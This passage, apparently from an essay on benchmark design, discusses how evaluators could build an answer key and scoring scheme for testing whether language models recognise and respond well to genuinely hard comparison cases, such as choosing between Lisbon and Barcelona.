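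The designers would also need an answer key. They could begin with cases that informed people still reliably find hard after discussing them, whichever philosophical explanation of the difficulty is right. New cases would take more work, because the designers would have to collect human judgements before any model had seen them.

The designers would need to mark a model separately for recognising a hard case and for responding well to it, since a model that calls Lisbon and Barcelona hard to compare and then picks Lisbon has at least recognised the case. They should also report missed hard cases separately from easy cases called hard. To combine those two figures into a single score, they would have to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case.
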